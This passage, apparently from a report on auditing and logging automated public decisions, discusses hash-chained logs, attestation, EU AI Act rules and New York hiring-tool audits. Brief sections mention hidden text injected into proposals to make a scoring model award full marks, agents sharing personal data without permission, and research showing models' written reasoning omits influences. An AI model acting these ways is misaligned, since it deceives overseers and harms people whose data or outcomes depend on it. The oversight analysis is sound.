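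| What the officer did | Stopped payment without opening the tenancy agreement | Did the officer check the evidence? |
| Reason | "Claimant overstated rent" | What does the claimant have to disprove? |
| Times | 3 March 2026: flag at 09:12, claim opened at 10:40, payment stopped at 10:42 | How long did the officer spend, and what evidence had arrived by then? |
| Officer | J. Marsh | Who can explain the decision? |

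The city has to copy the inputs into the entry. If it stored only a link to the landlord's record, a reviewer in June might find a corrected rent of 780 and see no reason for the flag. The city also has to record the threshold every time, because the model flags the highest-scoring 5 per cent of claims. If the city applies that rule week by week, the threshold depends on who else claimed, and a score of 0.83 could lead to a flag one week and not the next.

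A reviewer who has the inputs and version 2 of the model can rerun the claim and check that it scores 0.83. The reviewer can then change the landlord's figure to 780 and rerun it. If the score falls below 0.81, the claim would have passed with the correct rent. This only works if the company has kept version 2 itself, not just its version number. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU AI Act, also recommends unique identifiers for datasets and training runs, which would let the reviewer trace version 2 back to its training data.

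The officer's fields concern a different mistake. The model correctly detected that two figures disagreed, but the officer assumed the claimant's figure was wrong. If many of the 400 wrongful stops happened this way, showing officers the date of each figure might help more than retraining the model.

### Detecting changes to the log

If an officer spends two minutes on a claim and a household loses its home as a result, the officer has a motive to edit the log entry. A hash chain is a common way to make such edits detectable. A hash function turns any record into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the record normally produces a different fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it.

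A toy version, simple enough to check by hand, adds the previous fingerprint to the number in each entry, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits as the new fingerprint.

| Entry | Event | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model gives a score of 0.83 | (0 + 83) × 37 = 3,071 | 071 |
| 2 | The officer opens the claim at 10:40 | (71 + 1,040) × 37 = 41,107 | 107 |
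| 3 | The officer stops payment at 10:42 | (107 + 1,042) × 37 = 42,513 | 513 |

That evening the city sends the last fingerprint, 513, to the tribunal. Later, someone changes 10:40 to 10:20 to make it look as though the officer spent 22 minutes on the claim. The fingerprint for entry 2 should now be 367, because (71 + 1,020) × 37 = 40,367.

To check the chain, an auditor recalculates each fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint stored just before it, then compares the last one with the tribunal's copy. Which check fails depends on how much the forger has changed:

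| What the forger changes | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Tribunal's copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the time in entry 2 | Passes | **Fails** (367, not 107) | Passes | Passes |
| The time and the fingerprint in entry 2 | Passes | Passes | **Fails** (133, not 513) | Passes |
| The time and the fingerprints in entries 2 and 3 | Passes | Passes | Passes | **Fails** (133, not 513) |

Without the tribunal's copy, the third forgery would succeed. The log is therefore protected only if someone outside the city holds a recent fingerprint. Until the city sends one, its staff can rewrite the day's entries undetected. The toy function is also too weak for real use because it has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so a forger could soon find a false entry that matched. Real hash functions have so many possible fingerprints that nobody can do this in practice.

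Even a perfect chain cannot prove that an entry was true when someone wrote it, because it only reveals later changes. If the officer had typed 10:20 in the first place, every check would pass. The landlord's outdated figure would pass too.

The chain also cannot prove that the log is complete. Removing entry 2 later would break the chain, but an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap. The city can find some omissions by comparing the log with other records. If the payment system shows 1,000 stopped payments and the log has 996, four are missing. But if a supervisor told officers by phone to clear the backlog by Friday and nobody logged the call, there may be no other record of it.

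### Proving which model the city used

A tribunal may be able to demand the whole log, but the public usually cannot see it, because it contains private data and the company may want to keep its model secret. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes ways to check some facts about a decision without publishing the data or the model.

Their basic tool is the cryptographic commitment, which they compare to a document in a sealed envelope. The city would run a calculation on the model to produce a commitment and an opening key. It would publish the commitment and keep the model and the key. Nobody can work out the model from the commitment, and the city cannot later find a different model that fits it. If a claimant went to a tribunal in June, the city could hand over the model and the key, and the tribunal could confirm that this was the model the city committed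 to in January.

The timing of the commitment matters because an organisation could otherwise choose its rule to suit its targets. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a corrupt tax authority that picks the people it wants to audit, guesses what is in their tax returns and writes its selection rule to match. This would be much harder if the authority had to publish its commitment long before the returns arrived.

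A commitment does not stop the city from sealing a meaningless file or destroying the key. The tribunal would then know that the city had misbehaved, but not whether it was hiding a discriminatory model or had never had a proper one. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the authority could punish the city and assume the worst about the missing file.

They would prefer to prevent the problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the facts behind it. For each flag, the city would make separate commitments to the model, the claimant's data and the result. It would then publish a proof that this model, applied to this data, gives this result. A claimant could check that the city had used the same model for everyone without seeing the model or other people's data. The proof could also show, for example, that the result would have been the same if the claimant's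 gender were different.

These methods establish what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, which means that an organisation announced its rules and applied them consistently. The city's model could have this property even though only 15 per cent of its flags in group B are correct. The proof also would not cover the officer's judgement, because nobody can rerun it like a program.

The city might check some unflagged claims at random, because nobody knows how many ineligible claims the model misses. An official could abuse this by repeating the draw until a particular household came up. To prevent that, the city would have to record the seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices, and show that no official controlled it. In one real case, a court convicted an employee of an American lottery association who had installed software on the computer that drew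 the winning numbers and used what it revealed to buy winning tickets.

### Remote attestation

Zero-knowledge proofs still require too much computation for routine use with large language models. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes relying on computer hardware instead. The paper considers a public agency that uses a language model to score research proposals before a human panel decides which to fund. If the agency published its model and scoring criteria, applicants could tailor their proposals to them, but if it keeps them secret, applicants cannot tell whether it used the ones it had approved.

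The proposed procedure has five main steps:

1. When the agency adopts its policy, it publishes a signed list of fingerprints for the approved model, scoring criteria, instructions and software.
2. When a proposal arrives, the agency takes a fingerprint of the original file. It then removes hidden content, such as white text telling the model to award full marks, and takes a fingerprint of the cleaned version.
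3. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates even from the computer's operator. The processor takes fingerprints of what it has loaded and signs them with a key that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer. This signed statement is the remote attestation.
4. The environment signs a bundle that links the proposal, the model, the criteria and the output, and adds a timestamp from an outside authority.
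5. The agency stores the bundle in a log that it can only add to, and an auditor compares the fingerprints in it with the published list.

This would catch an agency that approved one model and ran another. Kroll and colleagues report a similar problem with American voting machines, where officials under pressure to fix faults or add features have in many cases used uncertified software updates. The proposal's two fingerprints would also help an auditor check whether the agency had removed more than hidden text.

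Bicakci says that attestation does not show whether the evaluation was fair or correct. A biased model would pass every check if the agency had approved it. The auditor also has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and an agency that keeps its own list of approved models has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer that an independent body keep it. The design has not been tried, and Bicakci leaves future users to measure its cost and the loss of speed.

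Like a zero-knowledge proof, the method could show the city that version 2 gave claim 20417 a score of 0.83, but the city would still rely on ordinary logging for its record of the officer's two minutes.

### What the AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and help the developer and the deployer monitor it. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, and not, for example, for a system that helps decide on housing benefit. The biometric systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result.

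Developers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the developer's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* contains the deployer's. If the city's model runs on the company's servers, the company may control most of the logs, so the city would need a contract that lets it see them.

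Six months may be too short. The city could delete the entry for 3 March in early September, and a household evicted in November could not use it in an appeal. The city could not easily defend six months as a suitable period for benefit decisions, but the Act lets the city choose the period.

These duties also start in December 2027, under the postponement that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

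Two draft technical standards are meant to supply the detail. The international draft, which the European standards body CEN has circulated as *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes a log entry as typically containing a time, a source, a type of event and the data itself. It gives a user's override of the system as one example of an event. Its introduction acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what to log until a system is running. The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, links the international one to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) notes that neither was final in June 2026. iTeh Standards, an authorised distributor of CEN's standards, lists publication dates of May 2027 for the European draft and June 2027 for the international one. Once the EU has cited a European standard in its Official Journal, developers who follow it are presumed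 to comply with the rules it covers.

The European draft defines traceability, for the purposes of Article 12, as the ability to work out from the logs whether the system was operating as the version on the market and within its intended purpose. The city's model was doing both when it flagged claim 20417. A log could therefore meet the definition by showing that the model worked as designed, without showing why this household lost its payment. The international draft has a similar emphasis. The German engineering association VDE summarises the information it requires in *EU AI Act* (2025). Most of that information concerns software errors and how the system handled them, but no software failed in the invented case.

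The European draft is stronger on how long to keep logs. If a system could cause irreversible harm, its logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. If the final version keeps this rule, it would help the evicted household much more than keeping logs for six months.

### How much personal data should a log contain?

The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A log that can reconstruct any decision is in tension with these requirements. If the city stored every input for all 40,000 claims, it would create a second database of poor households' rents, addresses and family circumstances, including 38,000 households that the model never flagged. A thief or a curious employee could misuse it. The log would also record how many minutes each officer spent on each claim, which managers could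 use for surveillance.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, so the city has to justify both what it keeps and what it deletes.

One reasonable compromise would be to keep full entries for the 2,000 flagged claims until the time for appeals has passed, and only the score, threshold and model version for the rest. But if the city later suspected that the model was missing ineligible claims in group A, it would no longer have the inputs to investigate. Bias audits involve a similar trade-off, since they need a record of each claimant's group.

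Deleting a household's data from the middle of a hash chain breaks the chain. The usual solution is to keep the personal data in a separate file and put only its fingerprint in the chain. But an ordinary fingerprint of a rent or a date of birth is easy to reverse, because a computer can try every plausible value until one matches. A commitment prevents this by mixing in a secret random value. If the city deletes both the data and the secret value, the chain still works and nobody can use the remaining commitment to guess the data. The city would still need legal advice on whether this counts as deletion.

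### Systems that act in many steps

The city's model does one thing, so one entry can cover its part in a decision. An AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, needs a record of each step. Suppose the city replaced its model with an agent that investigates claims, and the agent left this record:

| Step | Action and result | Permission | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
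| 1 | Looks up the landlord's record and finds a rent of 700 | May read the register | Head of benefits |
| 2 | Emails the landlord and gets no reply in two days | May send standard letters | Head of benefits |
| 3 | Asks a second agent to check the address, which reports two moves | None recorded | None recorded |
| 4 | Puts the payment on hold | Needs an officer's approval | J. Marsh, who approved 40 holds with one click |

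If the city had logged only the tools and their results, the record would have looked complete without showing that nobody had authorised the second agent to look into the household's address, or that the officer's approval was close to automatic. Those facts appear in the other two columns. The log should also include the rule that made the agent stop waiting for the landlord, because the household might have been fine if the agent had waited a third day.

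*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that current logs are inadequate because they usually cover inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors, while many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or human oversight that exists only on paper. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly argues that an organisational chart is not enough evidence of a deployer's oversight. It recommends recording the named reviewer, what that person may decide, what should make them intervene and whom they can turn to.

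Good records can show what agents did more reliably than why they did it. Suppose the city ran hundreds of these agents, and some of them began sharing households' details with each other without permission. If the city had logged every message, an investigator could work out which agents took part, when they started and what they sent. The investigator would have much weaker evidence of why they did it, and might have to rely on what the agents wrote about their own reasons.

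### Is a model's written reasoning a reliable record?

Many language models write out their reasoning in plain language before they answer or act. This text is itself model output and may leave out what influenced the answer, so a log that stores it may not show the full reason for a decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting that a certain answer was correct. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates for current models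 may be quite different. A quiz also differs from a housing claim, but the result still shows that fluent reasoning can leave out an influence that decided the answer.

Training could make the problem worse. If developers penalise a model when its written reasoning mentions shortcuts, the model may learn to stop mentioning them while still taking them.

A model's written reasoning is worth keeping because it can give an investigator leads and sometimes reveals misconduct directly. The city should label it as the model's output and seek confirmation from other evidence. If an agent wrote that it held a payment because of the rent, a reviewer could correct the rent figure and rerun the case several times, since a language model's answers can vary. If the agent kept holding the payment, the rent was probably not the whole reason. The reviewer can run this test only if the city has stored the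 inputs, the instructions and the exact version of the model. Remote attestation would not replace this test, because a signature on the model's explanation proves only that nobody altered the text afterwards.

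## What do independent audits add, and who complies with them?

Logs and model cards help only if someone reads them and has no reason to ignore what they contain. The city's staff could count flags by group in an afternoon, but they may not want to report a gap between groups in a model they bought. An independent audit gives this job to someone else. How much it adds depends on what the auditor can see, whom the auditor answers to and who decides whether to publish the results.

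| | What the auditor can see | Whom the auditor answers to | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal audit** by other staff of the developer or deployer | Potentially everything | Their own managers | The organisation |
| **Commissioned audit** by an outside firm | Whatever the contract allows | The client who pays | Usually the client, unless a law requires publication |
| **Investigation by outsiders**, such as researchers or journalists | Whatever a customer or member of the public can see | Nobody at the organisation | The investigators |

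An internal auditor could read the log entry for claim 20417 and see that the officer spent two minutes on it, but a manager could keep this out of the final report. A university researcher could publish any findings, but could not score a claim without the city's permission. Government audit offices can often both demand records and publish what they find, though they can examine only a few systems.

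Even auditors invited by the organisation often struggle to get the access they need. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists restricted data among the usual obstacles, along with disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor and which measure of fairness to use. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) suggest that companies that want to protect their models could let auditors run any test on company servers without giving them a copy of the model.

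### New York City's bias audits

The best evidence on compulsory audits comes from New York City, which in July 2023 became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially help an employer screen job applicants or choose employees for promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. It must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Employers bear these duties even though most of them rent the tools from software companies.

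The auditor has to calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The main result is the impact ratio:

*impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group*

In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, a hiring tool selects 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. This is the threshold in the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that American federal agencies use to decide whether a hiring practice needs a closer look. A ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination but does not prove it.

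Local Law 144 itself sets no pass mark. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer does not have to act on the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The rules also give little guidance on how to carry out an audit. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors must work out for themselves how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

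### What would the impact ratio show for the city?

Local Law 144 does not cover housing benefit, but the city could calculate the same ratio. If "selection" means not being flagged, the model selects 96 per cent of group A's claims and 92 per cent of group B's. The impact ratio for group B is 0.92 ÷ 0.96, or 0.96, which is well above 0.8 even though the model flags group B's claims twice as often as group A's.

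Both descriptions are correct. The ratio is close to 1 because the model flags few claims in either group. It flags 4 per cent of group A's claims, so the ratio would fall below 0.8 only if it flagged more than 23 per cent of group B's, almost six times group A's rate.

For tools that give each candidate a score, the law instead requires the auditor to count how many people in each group score above the median, the middle score for everyone. For the city, where a low score is better, the equivalent would be the share of claims below the median. If half of each group's claims fell below it, the impact ratio would be exactly 1, although group B had twice its share of the very high scores that lead to a flag. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the median because employers set their own thresholds, and few of these are likely to be at the median.

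| What the auditor counts | Group A | Group B | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with a score below the median (supposed) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Claims without a flag | 96% | 92% | 0.96 |
| Claims with a flag | 4% | 8% | 0.50 |
| Flags that are correct | 40% | 15% | 0.38 |

An auditor could therefore correctly report a ratio of either 1 or 0.38 for the same model. The last two rows matter most to claimants because they describe the flags. But a ratio of flag rates can also mislead, because it would still be 0.50 if the model flagged one claim in 10,000 in group A and two in 10,000 in group B, even though hardly anyone would be affected. Publishing the rates alongside the ratio avoids both problems.

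If the law doesn't specify which measure to use, a client can look for an auditor who prefers a flattering one. New York avoided this by prescribing the calculation, but that calculation can miss a gap like the city's.

### Who publishes an audit?

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked how many employers were following the law about four months after enforcement began. They had 155 Cornell students look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students searched as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found audit reports from only 18 employers and notices from only 13.

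These numbers do not mean that the other employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues give seven possible reasons for finding nothing. Some are innocent, such as not using an automated tool or sending notices by email. Others would be breaches, such as using a tool while still looking for an auditor, or paying for an audit and hiding the results. The employer may also have decided that the law does not apply to its tool, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is right. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because a researcher can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

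The problem comes from how New York defined the tools. An employer has to comply only if it relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties because one gives the score slightly less weight. Under a similar rule, the city could avoid an audit by saying that officers give the model's score no more weight than the tenancy agreement.

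Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Its reply is some evidence that the law changes behaviour, though applicants would benefit only if the people who replaced the tools were fairer than the tools.

There is also evidence that employers hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that in their experience many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer had removed a report with two low ratios from its website before the students began their search, though possibly because it had stopped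 using the tool.

An employer may have good financial reasons not to publish its audit results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation lasting a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the people suing. The law does not say whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant, so fines could add up, which weakens the incentive not to publish. But an employer that expects no fine still has little reason to publish.

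### How good are the published audits?

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500 list of the largest American companies. New York has no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address.

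In 53 per cent of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier study, which found only nine such ratios out of 386, because each audit contains many ratios and a small share of low ones can be spread over a large share of audits. The later study also covered many more audits. All the low ratios concerned race, or race and sex combined, so an audit that compared only men with women would have missed them.

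Missing data makes even the good ratios uncertain. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out because they are not allowed to guess. Suppose the earlier example, with 100 men and 100 women, also had 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have selected 40 of 150 women, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If it selected all 50, the ratio would rise to 1.2.

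Gerchick and colleagues calculated ranges like this for the real audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the people whose details were missing are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these people had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the figure was 28 per cent. The auditors could have narrowed the range by reporting how often the tool selected these people, but the law does not require this.

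Some audits had little connection with the employer that published them. The law lets employers pool their data, so a reader often cannot tell how much of the data came from a particular employer. The reports that JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies published on tools from the vendor HireVue seem to contain some of the same results. An auditor may also use test data when there are too few real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, so the audit did not measure how the tool treats real people.

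Readers could easily overestimate what these audits established. One software vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor used verdicts such as "passed", including in audits that lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Does New York enforce the law?

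In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department that enforces Local Law 144. The Comptroller called enforcement during the law's first two years "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one breach among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential breaches among the same companies.

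According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential breaches concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and how the companies had published the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits and so would probably gain from stricter enforcement.

All 32 companies had already published an audit, because the department took their names from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The review therefore did not cover employers that had not published one, and these may well include the worst offenders.

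The department relied mainly on complaints to find breaches. But an applicant who never received a notice may not know there is anything to complain about, and those who do complain may not get through. When the Comptroller's staff tested New York's public helpline, 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

Timko and Schmidt report that the department saw no evidence of widespread breaches and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, consult technical experts and check that employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint, to research why it received so few complaints or to investigate all the potential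 breaches the Comptroller had found.

The department has become more active since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November law firm briefing, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. It names algorithmic decisions as one of Levine's priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine plans to regulate AI mainly by enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. As of December 2026, however, it is not clear that any employer has paid a fine under Local Law 144.

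New York City's supervision of its own AI has similar weaknesses. In a separate report, the Comptroller's office found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 (City & State, 2026). City agencies still decided for themselves which AI tools to report, and some risk assessments were voluntary.

### Can an audit change a product?

The strongest evidence that audits can improve a system comes from an audit that nobody commissioned. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++) that labels faces as male or female. They used photographs of members of parliament and examined the results by skin type as well as gender. They needed no special access because the companies offered the software to any app developer. They sent the companies the results in December 2017 and published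 them, naming the companies, in February 2018.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the percentage-point difference between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IBM** (named) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
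| **Face++** (named) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| **Microsoft** (named) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| **Amazon** (not named) | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | – |
| **Kairos** (not named) | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | – |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women, the group with the most errors in 2018, fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. But for the same group, Amazon's software was wrong 31.4 per cent of the time and Kairos's 22.5 per cent.

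The comparison is not a proper experiment, because Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, which may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The named companies may also have already planned their new versions. But the publicity probably contributed, given the timing and the large improvement for the group that the audit had highlighted. The researchers had not shared their photographs with the companies, so the companies could not have simply trained their software on the test.

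A follow-up, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), suggests that the improvement was narrow. It tested several kinds of face analysis in October 2019, using photographs of 80 celebrities. By then, Amazon had also been named in a public audit, but another company, Clarifai, had not. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups, in percentage points.

| | Labelling gender | Estimating age |
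|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | 0.25 | 29.5 |
| **Amazon** | 0.5 | 29.1 |
| **Clarifai** | 19.1 | 11.2 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost no gap on the task that researchers had publicly audited, but a very large gap in estimating age. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only what an audit measures. If so, the city might respond to an audit of flag rates by equalising those rates while officers kept stopping payments wrongly.

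Some companies did more than fix the software. *Two-Face* (2021) notes that IBM stopped developing facial recognition technology and attributes this to audits, although other pressures may have contributed. It also cites later audits that found that differences between groups persisted in commercial products.

Raji and colleagues argue that auditors should examine how a company works as well as its test results. They cite studies of tax collection in Australia and Malaysia, where companies paid more of their tax after auditors checked their internal practices and not just their submitted accounts. An audit of this kind might have found that the city's officers never saw the date of the landlord's figure, which calculating flag rates could not reveal.

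These outsiders succeeded partly because they could test the products cheaply and publish freely. They also named several competitors at once, so each company could see that its rivals might improve first. None of these conditions apply to the city's model. Claimants cannot switch to another city's benefit office, and an outsider cannot test the model without the city's help.

### Who should pay the auditor?

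When outsiders cannot get access, a law or contract has to provide it, and the organisation being audited usually pays for the audit. In New York, an auditor is not independent if they work for the employer or the software vendor, helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. An ordinary audit fee evidently does not count as such an interest, and a vendor may commission an audit of its own tool. New York does not approve or license auditors, so a client who dislikes one auditor's approach can hire another.

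An auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Even if the auditor is honest, the employer can choose who does the audit, limit the data and sometimes suppress the report. This does not mean that most auditors are dishonest, and several in New York spoke frankly about their clients.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The platform pays for the audit, but the fee may not depend on the result, and the platform must publish a report. The scope is clearer than in New York because it depends on the number of users rather than on how a company describes its decisions, so regulators know which companies must be audited. Auditors still have an interest in keeping their clients, but these rules make it harder for clients to hide the findings.

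Six AI companies in the United States (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement implements voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before those standards exist. The value of the audits will depend on what the auditors can examine and whether they can publish criticism. Apollo Research had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra, and an auditor with that little time could not examine much.

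A field experiment on pollution suggests a better way to pay auditors. Wright and colleagues cite it among studies of false reporting by companies and their auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random to a random group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported emissions more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment does not show how much the source of payment mattered on its own.

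The city could copy most of this. The council could choose the auditor and pay from its own budget, a second firm could recount a sample of the flags, and the contract could commit the city in advance to publishing the results. This would cost more than letting the benefits office hire a firm, and the council might still not want to learn that the city had bought a bad model.

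## What must people be told, and what can they demand?

Officials and experts can read audits and model cards, but the claimant whose payment stopped on 3 March may have only the city's letter. It might read:

> We have reviewed your housing benefit claim using a range of information sources, which may include automated tools. Your claim did not meet our verification criteria, so we have suspended your payment. For more information about how we make decisions, please visit our website.

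Everything in this letter is true, but it gives the claimant nothing to check or dispute. The city could write a much more useful one from its log:

> On 3 March we stopped your housing benefit. A computer model picked out your claim for checking, and an officer, J. Marsh, then decided to stop the payment. You told us that your rent is 780 a month, but the figure we have from your landlord, dated January 2025, is 700. The officer relied on the landlord's figure and has not looked at your tenancy agreement. The model also used your two moves in the past year. If the landlord's figure had been 780, the model would not have picked out your claim. If 700 is wrong, please send us your tenancy agreement or a recent bank statement. A different officer, who can restart your payment, will reply within five working days. You can also appeal to the tribunal until 3 April.

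The second letter is useful because the claimant can compare its figures with their own papers, see which document would settle the matter, and send that document to someone with the power to restart the payment. Adding the model's formula or a paragraph about the city's commitment to fairness would not make it more useful. The city can write the sentence about 780 only if it has rerun the claim with that rent.

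Even this letter leaves out that only 15 per cent of the flags in group B are correct. That figure might help in an appeal, but none of the laws described below clearly requires the city to include it. How much of the rest the city must disclose depends on where the claimant lives and, in Europe, on what the officer did during those two minutes.

### Was a machine used?

Under the GDPR, an organisation must tell people about its automated decision-making, at least where Article 22 applies. That article covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". Because an officer makes the final decision, the city could argue that it does not have to mention its model.

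The EU AI Act closes most of this gap. Under Article 26, a deployer that uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it does so. For the city, this duty starts in December 2027. The words "may include automated tools" would be a poor way to comply, because the claimant still would not know whether the city had used the model on them.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies how computer programs use personal information to make significant decisions or contribute substantially to them, according to Min's *The ADM moment*. A claimant would have to find the policy, and would learn only what the organisation does in general, not how it reached the decision about them.

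Spain has gone further for employees. Since 5 October 2026, employers have had to tell each new worker in writing about automated systems that help decide matters such as pay, hours or dismissal, and explain the criteria these systems use. Existing workers can request the same information, which employers must provide within 30 working days (Rijo, 2026, *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*).

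### Does the officer's involvement remove the claimant's rights?

Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) counts refusing a social benefit as a legal effect. Whether Article 22 applies to the city therefore depends on whether the city's decisions are solely automated.

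European regulators' 2017 guidelines, as quoted by Rijo, require human involvement to be more than "a token review". Otherwise, an organisation could avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve". In a 2025 draft, the Dutch data protection authority added that reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the system and must use it when necessary.

In August 2026, the same Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a simpler case. Uber's software had blocked drivers' accounts because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the authority found no human intervention at all. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, which cooperated on the case, confirms the amount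 and the grounds.

Uber disputes the facts and has appealed. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The regulator says Uber has since stopped the practice, which ran from 2018 to 2022. The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, but the appeal could take years.

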